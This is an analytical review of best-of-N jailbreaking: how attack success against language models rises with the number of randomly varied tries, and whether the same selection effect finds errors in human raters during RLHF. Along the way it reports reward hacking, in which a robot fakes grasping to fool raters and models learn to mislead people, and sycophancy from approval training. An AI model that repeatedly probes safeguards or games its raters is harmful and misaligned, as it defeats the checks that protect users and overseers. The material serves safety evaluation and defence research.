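# What the scaling of best-of-N jailbreaking shows about selection against a fixed judge

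## Fixed judges, repeated sampling and the argument to be tested

A jailbreak is an input that gets past a language model's safeguards. Best-of-N jailbreaking searches for one by making small random changes to the form of a request that the model's developer trained it to refuse, and submitting new variations until the model answers or the number of tries reaches N. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. They found that the share of harmful requests that got through rose along a smooth curve as N grew, reaching 78% at 10,000 tries for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of the time.

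Little in this set-up is specific to language models. It needs a judge that makes occasional mistakes and does not learn from the attempts made on it, and somebody who keeps trying. A spam filter fits that description. A person paid to rate a chatbot's answers more or less fits it too, and AI developers use such ratings to train their models. If the jailbreaking curve describes judges in general, it may also describe the raters whose approval those models are trained to get.

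### Three fixed judges

A fixed judge is anything that accepts, rejects or scores candidates and does not change in response to what people submit. An item is the request, question or task on which somebody tries the judge, and a candidate is one version of that item, or one answer to it, submitted to the judge. One item can have thousands of candidates.

A model trained to refuse harmful requests is a fixed judge, and its verdict is whether it answers. In an experiment like the one Hughes and colleagues ran, the same model receives the first variation of a request and the ten-thousandth.

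A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, can do the same job from outside the model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a two-stage system. A check on the model's internal activity, which takes little compute, screens every exchange, and a stronger classifier then examines both sides of the suspicious ones. In a month of use the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, and in 198,000 attempts testers found one high-risk vulnerability. The testers were people looking for weaknesses rather than a machine drawing random variations of one request, so the result shouldn't be read as a one-in-198,000 chance per try. The classifier is also fixed only temporarily. Anthropic built this version after testing exposed weaknesses in the previous one.

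*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the human example. Wen and colleagues recruited 35 people through a freelancing site to answer questions about long passages. For each question, the rater saw two possible answers and a model's argument for the one it had chosen, and had three minutes to decide which was correct. No rater saw the same question twice, because a second look might have made the rater better at judging it. Since people learn, a person is a fixed judge in a looser sense than a program is, in that habits, instructions and time limits stay roughly the same over a stretch of rating work.

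All these judges can commit a false acceptance, which means accepting, or giving a top score to, something they were meant to reject or rank low. The refusing model does this when it answers a harmful request, and the rater does it when it marks a wrong answer correct. Hughes and colleagues also had to deal with false acceptances in their own grading. They used a second model to grade the outputs for harmfulness, and because it made mistakes too, people reviewed every output it flagged.

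### Two ways of sampling against a judge

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) distinguishes verification, which accepts or rejects each candidate on its own, from ranking, which picks the best of several. Each is used with a different form of sampling.

Search until accepted stops at the first candidate the judge accepts. For example, a customer who wants a bank charge refunded might keep calling the helpline, wording the request a little differently each time, until one call ends in a refund. The final outcome doesn't show the earlier refusals.

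This makes the judge's two kinds of mistake very unequal. Wrongly rejecting a good candidate only prolongs the search slightly, while wrongly accepting a bad one ends the search with that candidate as the result. Stroebl and colleagues studied this in programming, where a model writes solutions until one passes a set of automatic tests. Some wrong programs pass, and drawing more samples doesn't lower the chance that a program that has passed is wrong. Their example of a judge without this defect is a proof checker, since any proof it accepts is correct. Repeated sampling is harmless with such a judge, however long it continues, and causes trouble only when the judge can accept bad candidates.

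Top-score selection, by contrast, samples N candidates and keeps the one the judge scores highest. There is no pass mark, so one candidate always wins. A photographer who takes sixty portraits and keeps the one that looks best on the camera's small screen will keep one even when all sixty are poor. Rho and Lee (2025) criticize the usual practice for this reason in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*. They argue that on hard prompts it returns the least bad of many unacceptable answers, and that the risk of a false acceptance grows with the number of samples.

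The effect of a judge's leniency depends on whether answers are selected by highest score or by a pass mark. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, write a judge's score as the sum of the answer's true quality, an offset that is the same for every answer to a given prompt, and an error particular to the answer. When the highest score wins, the offset has no effect because it raises all the candidates equally, and only the error particular to the answer can change which one wins. When answers only have to reach a pass mark, the offset counts in full, because a lenient judge lifts mediocre answers above the pass mark.

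Despite its name, best-of-N jailbreaking keeps sampling until an attempt is accepted. Training on human ratings is closer to choosing the highest-scoring sample, so any argument from jailbreaking to training has to account for this difference.

### Single tries, noise and stable error

The single-try probability, p, is the chance that the judge falsely accepts one random try on a given item. If p is 1 in 100 and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one false acceptance is about 63% in 100 tries and about 95% in 300.

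Each item has its own p, and an average over items can hide how much p varies. Two judges could both falsely accept 1% of single tries and still differ in this way. For the first judge, p is 1% on every item. The second accepts every try on one item in a hundred and no tries on the rest. After a thousand tries per item, the first judge has accepted at least one try on almost every item, and the second has still done so on only one in a hundred. Jailbreaking researchers report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which at least one of N tries succeeds. How that rate rises with N depends on how p varies across requests.

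A false acceptance may not recur if the judge evaluates the same candidate again. Verdict noise is the part of a judge's error that changes between repeated evaluations of the same candidate, and stable error is the part that recurs.

In an excerpt from *Noise* published by Character Lab, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein illustrate something close to this distinction with a short exercise. The reader tries five times in a row to stop a watch at exactly ten seconds without looking. The scatter in the five results is noise. If they also average nine seconds, the one-second shortfall is bias. An article in The Conversation about the same book gives a more consequential example, in which a fingerprint analyst examines the same print twice, with no other information, and calls it a match the first time and inconclusive the second.

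Stable error includes more than bias in the stopwatch sense. A rater can be right on average, neither strict nor lenient, and still fall for confident wrong answers every time while marking down hesitant right ones. Next Big Idea Club's piece on *Noise* separates differences in sentencing between tough and lenient judges (level noise) from one judge's day-to-day variation (occasion noise). The two look alike to someone whose submissions go to a new rater each time, because either can change how the same candidate fares on the next try.

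Verdict noise and stable error can produce the same success curve for an item, but they differ in whether the selected candidate will pass again. Suppose p is 1 in 100 and a candidate has just passed. If verdict noise let it through, it will usually fail when resubmitted, whereas if it is the one variation in a hundred that hits a stable error, it will pass again.

*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) gives a clear example of a stable error. The judge was a language model scoring short programs. On a task that required merging number ranges that touch, it gave full marks to a program that also merged ranges that do not touch, and it cited the faulty line as a reason for the mark. When asked to write the program itself, the judge succeeded once in three attempts and its answers contained versions of the same misunderstanding, so asking it for a second opinion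 would not have helped much.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) treats leniency in general as an error in a consistent direction, which an optimizer can therefore exploit. That seems right for leniency towards particular faults. But if a judge is equally lenient towards all the answers to a prompt, that leniency is the offset in Afrin and Shihab's sum, and choosing the top-scored answer cannot exploit it.

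### How selection reaches the rater

Selection against human raters happens indirectly, through a reward model, because no developer shows one person ten thousand versions of an answer. A reward model is a program that developers fit to human judgements and use to score answers. The standard training procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) set out its statistics in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

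Raters see two answers to the same prompt and say which is better. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the usual assumption links scores to choices by

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If the scores are equal, raters are equally likely to prefer either answer. If A leads by one point, raters prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by two points, about 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The developer then adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, as measured by KL divergence. Alternatively, the developer leaves the language model unchanged, samples N answers and returns the highest-scoring one.

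The formula treats disagreement among raters as randomness around a true difference in quality, so noise in their verdicts tends to average out given enough comparisons. But if most raters share a mistake, the reward model learns to reward it, because it looks the same as a real preference in the recorded choices.

For this reason, Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities: correctness, the rating a person with limited time would give, and the training reward, which stands in for that rating. The training reward inherits the human raters' weaknesses and usually has faults of its own. Selection against the reward model can find either kind of fault, but only answers that exploit an inherited one will also fool people. An answer that exploits a fault specific to the reward model may look absurd to a human reader, who can then reject it. Wen and colleagues therefore consider misleading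 people harder than exploiting the reward model, since the language model is trained on the reward model's scores and not on the human ratings.

An early case of this is almost as old as the method. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on non-experts' choices between pairs of short clips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that one robot, which was supposed to grasp an object, instead put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The raters could not judge depth from that angle. Thick lines drawn into the scene as a depth cue solved the problem, and adding them amounts to changing the judge.

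Large commercial systems use human verdicts too. OpenAI said that its 25 April 2025 update to ChatGPT added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an additional reward signal, and that this and other changes may together have made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to flatter and agree with users. The update is a practical example of selection on user approval, but the effect of that selection can't be isolated because OpenAI made several changes at once.

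### The argument in four steps

The case for carrying the jailbreaking result over to people runs as follows.

1. Random variation alone, with no skill or inside knowledge behind it, gets past trained safeguards.
2. The rate of success rises predictably with the number of tries, N.
3. A human rater is also a fixed judge with errors.
4. So selection against human ratings should find the raters' errors, and find them at a predictable rate.

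The measurements on jailbreaking, which come next, test steps 1 and 2. Step 2 is still in dispute because *Escaping Alignment* (2026) denies that success follows a clean power law, which Hughes and colleagues fitted to their data. The section on the mathematics of the curve examines that dispute and tests how far the prediction can be extended.

The next two sections cover the move from step 2 to step 4. The first, on noisy verdicts and stable errors in machine judges, examines whether repeated tries find lasting weaknesses or succeed by chance. The second, on choosing the highest-scored candidate, examines whether a pattern as regular as the jailbreaking curve appears when the judge ranks answers instead of deciding whether to let each one through.

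The experiments with human raters test step 3 and the first half of step 4. Few people would deny that raters make errors, so the experiments need to test whether selection finds those errors and makes them more frequent in what the raters approve. The second half of step 4, the predictable rate, is a much stronger claim. It is discussed in a separate section on whether the inference from models to human raters holds. The robot hand is an example of selection finding a rater's error, but it doesn't show how many tries it would take to find the next one. What developers should do about limits on selection depends on how much of step 4 is true.

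## How attack success rose with the number of sampled variations

The first two steps of the argument rest mainly on experiments that Hughes and colleagues ran in 2024, on models of that year. They took 159 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests used to test whether models refuse. They submitted each request to a model up to 10,000 times, with new random changes to its spelling and capitalization each time, and stopped when a grading model flagged an answer as harmful. The changes left the request readable. Human reviewers then counted an answer as a success if it contained information relevant to the request, even if incomplete, although most successes were thorough.

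Repeating the whole search many times would have been expensive, so Hughes and colleagues simulated further runs by bootstrapping, drawing recorded attempts at random until one succeeded. The published curves average 100 simulated runs. If no attempt at a request succeeded in the real run, none can succeed in a simulated one, so the procedure in effect gives that request a success probability of zero.

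### Success rates on the models of 2024

For six of the models, the share of text requests that got through was as follows.

| Model | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.1% | 85.1% | 94.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 65.8% | 84.8% | 92.5% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 74.4% | 88.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.2% | 62.7% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18.4% | 41.6% | 63.5% |
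| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.1% | 29.6% | 49.7% |

When Hughes and colleagues sent each of the 159 requests once, unchanged, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered one (0.6%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered none.

On the Claude and GPT models, 53% to 71% of the requests that succeeded within 10,000 tries had already succeeded within 100, compared with 22% to 30% on the two Gemini models. Running 100 tries against GPT-4o cost about $9.

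Two of the systems had extra defences. Circuit breaking trains a model so that its internal processing breaks off when it starts to produce harmful text. A small Llama 3 model with this defence still answered 52% of the requests, compared with 94% for the similar Llama 3.1 without it. Cygnet, a commercial system from the security firm Gray Swan, adds undisclosed defences to circuit breaking. Random variation alone got it to answer 5% of the requests in 6,000 tries. Hughes and colleagues reached their headline figure of 67% for Cygnet only after they had also tuned the instructions given to the model. Step 1 of the argument, that random variation needs no skill, therefore holds for most of the systems they tested but not for the best-defended one.

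The method also worked with images and sound. When the researchers put the requests into pictures with varying layouts, attacks succeeded within 7,200 tries on 25% of requests for Gemini 1.5 Pro and up to 88% for Claude 3 Opus. With spoken requests that varied in speed, pitch and background noise, attacks succeeded on 59% to 87% of requests across four models. Images were less effective than text on every model that accepted both. On GPT-4o, for example, image attacks succeeded on 56% of requests, compared with 87% for text attacks with the same number of tries.

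The version of the paper published at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, gives the same success rates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 10,000 tries. It also reports that the method works on o1, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. In an online discussion of the work, Hughes and colleagues gave a success rate of 69.2% for the smaller o1-mini at 3,000 tries, compared with near 90% for GPT-4o-mini. Training a model to reason seems to have helped somewhat, but not nearly enough to stop the attack.

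### Varied requests and plain repetition

Because a language model's output is partly random, an unchanged request can get through by chance. To find out how much of the rise this explains, Hughes and colleagues sent each plain request 500 times. On three leading models, varied requests succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often as plain ones after 500 tries. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered about 23% of the requests in varied form, and the reported ratio implies that it answered about 7% when the plain request was repeated.

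They also set the sampling temperature to zero, so that the models departed from their most probable next word as rarely as possible. Repeating an unchanged prompt then gained almost nothing, except on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Random variation still worked, though its success rate fell by between 0.7% for Claude 3 Opus and 27.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Most of the search's success therefore comes from changing the input rather than from the model's randomness. The section on noisy verdicts covers whether a variation that has succeeded once will succeed again.

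### The fitted curve

Hughes and colleagues described the rise with the formula

−ln(ASR) = aN^(−b),

where ASR is the attack success rate as a fraction and ln is the natural logarithm. The left-hand side is large when few requests get through and falls to zero when all of them do. Near full success it is almost the same as the share of requests still unbroken (at 95% success it is 0.051). The constant a sets how large this shortfall is at the start, and the exponent b sets how fast it shrinks as N grows. A relation of this kind, in which one quantity changes as a fixed power of another, is a power law, and it makes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

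Two points are enough to work out a and b. The calculation below is arithmetic on the table's figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Hughes and colleagues did not publish it. At N = 100 the left-hand side is −ln(0.4119) = 0.887, and at N = 10,000 it is −ln(0.7799) = 0.249. It shrinks by a factor of 3.57 while N grows by a factor of 100, so

b = ln(3.57) / ln(100) ≈ 0.28, and a = 0.887 × 3.57 ≈ 3.2.

The line through those two points gives 62.5% at N = 1,000, where the measured rate was 62.7%. The formula therefore describes this model very well within the range of the data.

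Beyond that range, the formula implies slow progress. Reaching 90% would take roughly 220,000 tries per request, and reaching 99% about a billion. Each halving of the gap to 100% takes about twelve times as many tries as the one before. Hughes and colleagues put the cost of 10,000 tries against Sonnet at $1,352. At the same price per try, 90% would cost about $30,000 and 99% about $150 million. The rise is predictable, but an attacker may never be able to afford success on the last few requests. The 99% figure extrapolates to a hundred thousand times more tries than anybody ran, so it illustrates the formula and shouldn't be read as a forecast.

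The figures above are for random variation alone. When Hughes and colleagues combined it with another published jailbreaking technique, they needed 28 times fewer tries to reach a 74% success rate on Sonnet.

The table suggests that the exponent varies between models, although *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* describes it as consistent across many of them. The same two-point arithmetic gives 0.25 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.47 for GPT-4o-mini. Halving the shortfall takes about sixteen times as many tries at 0.25, but only four to five times as many at 0.47. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, also note that the slope varies substantially with the attack, the model and the program that grades the answers, and that nobody knows it in advance. If they are right, a developer can't take the exponent from one system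 and apply it to another.

Defences also differ in whether they change a or b. A defence that only raises a multiplies the number of tries an attacker needs by a fixed factor, while one that lowers the exponent b makes each further gain take more tries than the last. A commenter on the online post asked whether any defence lowered b. Hughes and colleagues replied that circuit breaking changed the exponent "a bit" compared with the undefended Llama 3. They expected classifiers on inputs and outputs to change it significantly, but had not yet measured this.

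### Forecasts from fewer tries

Because a curve can fit existing data and still predict badly, Hughes and colleagues refitted theirs using only the first 1,000 tries and compared its prediction with the success rate at the end of the run. The average error was 4.4 percentage points for text at 10,000 tries, and 6.3 for images and 2.5 for sound at 7,200. Across all models and kinds of input, it was 4.6 points. The rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o rose by only about 15 points between 1,000 and 10,000 tries, so an error of four or five points is close to a third of the change being predicted.

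The forecasts were also consistently too low for the models that ended with high success rates. One reason is the bootstrapping, which treats every request not yet broken as unbreakable. When Hughes and colleagues assigned those requests small success probabilities instead, the error fell from 5.0 to 3.3 points for GPT-4o and from 3.3 to 0.9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But with the same correction, the forecasts overestimated success with images by 32% for Sonnet and 26% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The correction requires a different guess for each model about how many of the unbroken requests would eventually break, and how soon.

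Some curves deviated from the straight line. GPT-4o's success rose a little faster than a power law at large N. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 seemed to plateau, which Hughes and colleagues attributed to their grader. It had misclassified some harmless answers as harmful, which ended the search on those requests. Human reviewers later reclassified the answers as failures, but nobody resumed the search. The plateau is therefore poor evidence of a real ceiling.

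Feng and colleagues forecast more accurately with a different method. They estimate how the single-try probability varies across requests and derive the curve from that. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for their simpler baseline method. This supports step 2 better than the original forecasts do, although it also covers only a tenfold increase in tries.

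### Models of 2025 and 2026

Feng and colleagues also tried random variation on GPT-4.1-mini, which OpenAI released in 2025. Random variation did worse on a single try than ADV-LLM, an attack that uses a model trained to write adversarial text, but did better by 15 tries. At 1,000 tries, its success rate was 92.62%, compared with 75.16% for ADV-LLM, according to *Best-of-N Risk Amplification*, a summary of the study by Promptfoo, which makes AI testing tools. In the 2024 experiments, the success rate against GPT-4o-mini was 85% after as many tries. The grading differed, so the two figures don't show that the newer model was weaker, but there is no sign that it was much stronger.

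For the most recent models, most public figures on attack success by number of tries come from a different kind of test, called prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the web pages, emails and files that an AI agent reads as it works. The model is still the judge, and it commits a false acceptance when it follows a hidden instruction. But the tries come from collections of attacks written by people, or from a program that improves its attacks as it goes, rather than from random variations of one text.

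Such tests are hard to compare. As *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out, the attack success rate rises with the number of tries allowed even if the attack gets no better. The rate also depends on who or what grades the responses, and a count of responses leaves out the computation used to prepare each attack. Few developers publish results for several numbers of attempts. In June 2026 VentureBeat compared four developers and found that Anthropic reported such a series for injection attacks, OpenAI gave a single score, and Google and Meta had no such series. Most of the public evidence is therefore about Claude models and comes from Anthropic itself.

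A Gray Swan benchmark uses attacks that have worked against several models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the benchmark's success rates against Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, as 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. Between ten and a hundred attempts, the exponent is about 0.37, which is within the range of the 2024 models. The success rate again rises quickly and then more slowly, though three points can't establish a power law.

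By July 2026 the rates were much lower. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on how it tested the model, Anthropic used a newer benchmark built with Gray Swan and several government institutes and developers. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and 2.0% with fifteen. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. The rate for Opus 5 was still ten times higher at fifteen attempts than at one.

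The same system card gives results for Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that had 200 attempts at each scenario. These are the figures for models reasoning before they act:

| Model and setting | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 23 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5, coding, with added safeguard | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
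| Claude Opus 4.8, computer use | 7.14% | 7 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |

Without the added safeguard, Opus 5 followed hidden instructions in about half a percent of attempts in both coding and computer use. Shade broke a third of the 40 coding scenarios but only one of the 14 computer-use scenarios. If every attempt had been independent and equally likely to succeed, 200 attempts per scenario would have broken about 27 of the coding scenarios and 9 of the computer-use scenarios. The successes were instead concentrated in fewer scenarios, and in computer use all of them, about 15 in 2,800 attempts, came from a single scenario. Shade may have added to this concentration by repeating what had already worked.

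In tests for harmful answers, too, an attacker can break many scenarios even when few of its attempts succeed. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a developer's use of Shade on its own model. Individual attempts rarely succeeded in any domain, but the attacker still broke most of the scenarios involving cyberattacks, influence operations and other harmful content. It broke fewer than half of those in biology and chemistry.

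Safeguards can also appear more effective against one attempt than against 200. In computer use, Anthropic found in November 2025 that added safeguards cut the single-attempt attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 14.2% to 9.1%, while the rate within 200 attempts rose from 85.7% to 92.9%. The increase is probably due to chance, since there were few scenarios, but the safeguards gave no visible protection against repeated attempts. VentureBeat reports that a few months later, safeguards for Claude Opus 4.6 lowered the 200-attempt rate in a graphical interface from 78.6% to 57.1%, and that in a restricted coding environment no attempt succeeded even without them.

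The strongest result is for web browsing, where Anthropic recorded no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 environments when safeguards inspected both what the model read and what it was about to do. But the attacker had ten attempts in each environment, and a test of that size would usually miss a weakness that shows up once in several thousand tries. Anthropic argues that its tests with adaptive attackers otherwise favour the attacker, who can practise on the test scenarios and try again without being caught; real attackers usually can't do either.

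Independent testers have found the same concentration of early successes in 2026 models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used attacks that rewrite a refused request step by step. With one of these methods, 247 of the 477 successes against Claude Fable 5 came at the first step, as did 364 of the 670 against its successor, Fable 5.1. Further rewriting added little by the third step. The most effective attack on Fable 5.1 reframed the request only once, and it was also the cheapest attack in the study.

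## Why the average curve is close to a power law, and how far it can be extended

On the Claude and GPT models of 2024, the first 100 tries broke more requests than the next 9,900. (A request "breaks" when at least one try on it succeeds.) The models were the same on every try, so the slowdown came from differences among the requests. The easy ones broke early, so the later tries went to requests that had been hard from the start.

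Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) showed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* how this sorting can produce a power law. They used jailbreaking data from Hughes and Price, who were among the co-authors, and data that Brown and colleagues collected in 2024 by having language models attempt the same mathematics problems up to 10,000 times. The average success rate on the mathematics problems also followed a power law of the same form, although that task involved no attack.

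### From one request to the average

If every try on a single request succeeds with the same probability p, regardless of earlier tries, then N tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. This probability falls exponentially with N, because each further try multiplies it by 1 − p. If p is 1%, the chance that every try has failed halves every 69 tries.

The fitted power laws fall far more slowly than an exponential, with each halving taking several times as many tries as the one before. If the chance of failure on each request falls exponentially, it isn't obvious why the average over requests should be close to a power law.

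Schaeffer and colleagues checked for the exponential fall on each request and problem, and found it in both data sets, even where the average followed a power law. The check is more convincing for mathematics than for jailbreaking, because Brown and colleagues ran all 10,000 attempts on every problem, while Hughes and colleagues stopped at the first success and sent their attempts in batches of 60. A typical broken request therefore had only one or a few successes from which to estimate its p. Schaeffer and colleagues concede in an appendix that "independent attempts" is not a fully correct description of the jailbreaking data, but they regard the effect as minor. That seems fair for the argument as a whole, since the exponential fall follows from independence alone, but the effect makes precise estimates of how p varies between requests less reliable.

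To get from single requests to the average, let f(p) be the density of p over the requests, that is, how thickly they lie around each value. The share still unbroken after N tries is

1 − ASR = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^N f(p) dp.

When N is large, (1 − p)^N is close to zero unless p is around 1/N or smaller. After 1,000 tries, nearly all the unbroken requests have a p of a few in a thousand or less. The rest of the curve depends on how many requests have a p even closer to zero.

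### Two judges with the same average

We can call the earlier judge, whose p is 1% on every item, the even judge. For a second, uneven judge, p varies across items according to a Beta distribution, a standard two-parameter family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. With parameters of 0.3 and 29.7, its mean is also 0.3 / (0.3 + 29.7) = 1%. On most items, p is well below that mean. It is below 1 in 10,000 on nearly a fifth of items and above 1% on more than a quarter.

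For a Beta distribution the integral has an exact solution, which Schaeffer and colleagues derive. With these parameters it is

1 − ASR = Γ(30) Γ(29.7 + N) / [Γ(29.7) Γ(30 + N)],

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to numbers that are not whole. For large N this is very nearly 2.76 × N^(−0.3), a power law. The table compares the two judges.

| Tries per item | Unbroken, even judge | Unbroken, uneven judge | Mean p of the uneven judge's unbroken items |
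|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 92% | 0.75% |
| 100 | 37% | 64% | 0.23% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 34% | 0.029% |
| 10,000 | effectively 0 | 17% | 0.003% |

After ten tries, it would take a very large test to tell the judges apart. After a thousand, one has falsely accepted a try on practically every item, but the uneven judge still hasn't done so on a third of them. Each further tenfold increase in tries halves that share, because 10^(−0.3) is almost exactly one half.

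The slowdown occurs because the items with high p break early, leaving those with low p. As the last column shows, the mean p among the unbroken items falls from 1% to 0.003%, although no item's p changes.

### What the exponent measures

Schaeffer and colleagues prove two theorems that cover any smooth distribution of p, not only the Beta distribution. Both theorems concern only the part of the distribution near zero.

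The first theorem starts from the spread and arrives at the curve. Suppose that for small p the density behaves like a power of p,

f(p) ≈ C p^(b−1),

with C and b both positive. Then for large N

−ln(ASR) ≈ C Γ(b) N^(−b).

A power law in the number of tries therefore appears whenever the density near zero is a power law, and the exponent b is the same in both.

The converse theorem infers the density of p near zero from the curve. If −ln(ASR) ≈ A N^(−b) for large N, then the density must satisfy f(p) ≈ [A / Γ(b)] p^(b−1) as p approaches zero, provided that it is reasonably smooth there and that no positive fraction of items has p exactly zero.

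After N tries, the items still unbroken are roughly those with p below 1/N. If the density of p is C p^(b−1), the share of items below 1/N is (C/b) N^(−b), which has the right exponent. Replacing (1 − p)^N with e^(−Np) and integrating with u = Np gives the exact constant, C Γ(b) instead of C/b. Near full success, −ln(ASR) and the unbroken share are almost equal, so the result also applies to −ln(ASR), which Hughes and colleagues plotted.

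If the exponent is 1, the density is flat near zero, with as many items between 0 and 0.001 as between 0.001 and 0.002. If it is above 1, items thin out towards zero, and if it is below 1, they pile up there. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the whole curve for six of the models in the jailbreaking data and got exponents from 0.256 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.492 for GPT-4o-mini, so requests pile up near zero for all six. For the Pythia family of small open models on mathematics problems, the exponent rises with model size, from 0.194 for the smallest to 0.370 for the largest.

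If p has a minimum above zero, the average eventually falls exponentially instead of following a power law. For example, when p is spread evenly between 0 and some upper limit, the average follows a power law with an exponent of 1. Raising the lower limit to 0.001 makes the fall eventually exponential, because even the hardest items then have a p of 0.001, and a few thousand tries will break nearly all of them.

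The exponent therefore describes how difficulty varies across a set of items. It doesn't describe the judge's behaviour on any single item, where p stays the same on every try. A different set of requests could give the same model a different exponent. Schaeffer and colleagues offer two conjectures about why benchmarks have the right spread of difficulty. Benchmark designers may deliberately choose problems that range from fairly easy to very hard, and researchers may be more likely to take an interest in a data set that shows a neat power law. If either is right, the power law is partly a product of how people build and choose tests.

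To lower the exponent, a defence has to reduce p much more on some requests than on others, so that more requests have a p close to zero. Dividing every p by ten raises only the constant a. In the Beta example, 10,000 tries would then leave 34% of requests unbroken instead of 17%.

Schaeffer and colleagues set out to explain why Llama 3 8B is an exception. In their version of the jailbreaking data, its −ln(ASR) fell faster than any power law, although each individual request showed the usual exponential fall. They attribute this to every request breaking within the permitted number of tries, so the data contained no very hard requests to slow the average's fall. The same thing happens to the even spread with a floor at 0.001.

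The explanation is mathematically sound, but it fits poorly with the plateau that Hughes and colleagues reported for Llama 3 and attributed to their grader. Both descriptions could be right if Schaeffer and colleagues counted the grader's original verdicts. In any case, a few very hard requests can determine whether a curve bends up or down, and small differences in grading can change how many such requests there are.

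### Forecasts from a Beta distribution

If the spread of p determines the curve, it makes sense to estimate the spread and calculate the curve from it. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this on synthetic data, where they knew the true exponent. Their estimate of the exponent had about a tenth of the relative error of an estimate from a straight line fitted to the curve.

Feng and colleagues built a forecasting method on the same idea in January 2026. They submit each request n times and count the successes, then find the Beta distribution that makes the whole set of counts most probable. The first parameter of that distribution, α, is the exponent. Their preferred forecast starts from the success rate already measured at n tries and extends it:

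ASR(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) × (n/N)^α.

For example, if 60% of requests break within 100 tries and α is 0.4, the unbroken share shrinks by a factor of 10^0.4, or about 2.5, between the hundredth try and the thousandth. It falls from 40% to about 16%, so the forecast is that 84% of requests break within 1,000 tries.

They compare this with a simpler method that treats each request's observed success rate as its true rate, and so forecasts that a request with no successes in 100 tries will never break. The bootstrapping in the original experiments had the same flaw. The Beta fit avoids it by allowing for a p that is small but above zero. If p is 1 in 500, for example, 100 tries will often produce no successes.

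The data cover the 159 HarmBench requests under twelve combinations of three kinds of attack, two target models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two graders. Success was close to 100% in several combinations, which makes those results easy to forecast. For best-of-N jailbreaking proper, which varies the text at random, the four forecast errors range from 0.9 to 6.1 percentage points and average 2.8. The largest was on GPT-4.1-mini with the stricter grader, where the forecast was 82.5% and the measured rate was 88.6%.

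Nine of the twelve forecasts were too low and two were too high. The errors are small, so this may not mean much, but it is what we would expect if the exponent rose as N grew. The original forecasts by Hughes and colleagues were also too low for the models that ended with high success rates.

The method works with relatively little data. Its average error was 1.7 points with 160 requests, 2.1 with 80 and 2.9 with 40. Feng and colleagues also invert the formula to predict how many tries it takes to reach a 95% success rate. From 200 tries per request, they predicted 466 for random variation against Llama 3.1 8B, and the true figure was 484. In another combination, with a trained attack model, they predicted 382, and the true figure was 320. Both predictions extrapolate by only a factor of about two.

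They also note that the fitted α and β depend on the chosen set of requests and may not carry over to another. Their method can also give a confidence interval for a forecast, but the interval reflects only the uncertainty in α and assumes the Beta shape is right. There is some reason to doubt that assumption. Schaeffer and colleagues needed a third parameter to fit the same kind of data well, because the largest p in a set is often only around 0.01 or 0.1, while a standard Beta distribution extends to 1. Starting the forecast from a measured success rate partly corrects for this mismatch.

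Feng and colleagues comment that risk grows quickly when α is small, but by their own formula it grows slowly.

### Exponential growth under stronger attacks

In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) found curves that did not follow a power law at all. They took harmful requests from HarmBench and from AdvBench, a similar public set, and added adversarial text produced by two published attack methods. They call the added text prompt injection, but it is unrelated to the tests on AI agents described in the previous section. They sampled repeated answers to the same prompt, whereas Hughes and colleagues had varied the prompt on every try. A small Mistral model graded the answers.

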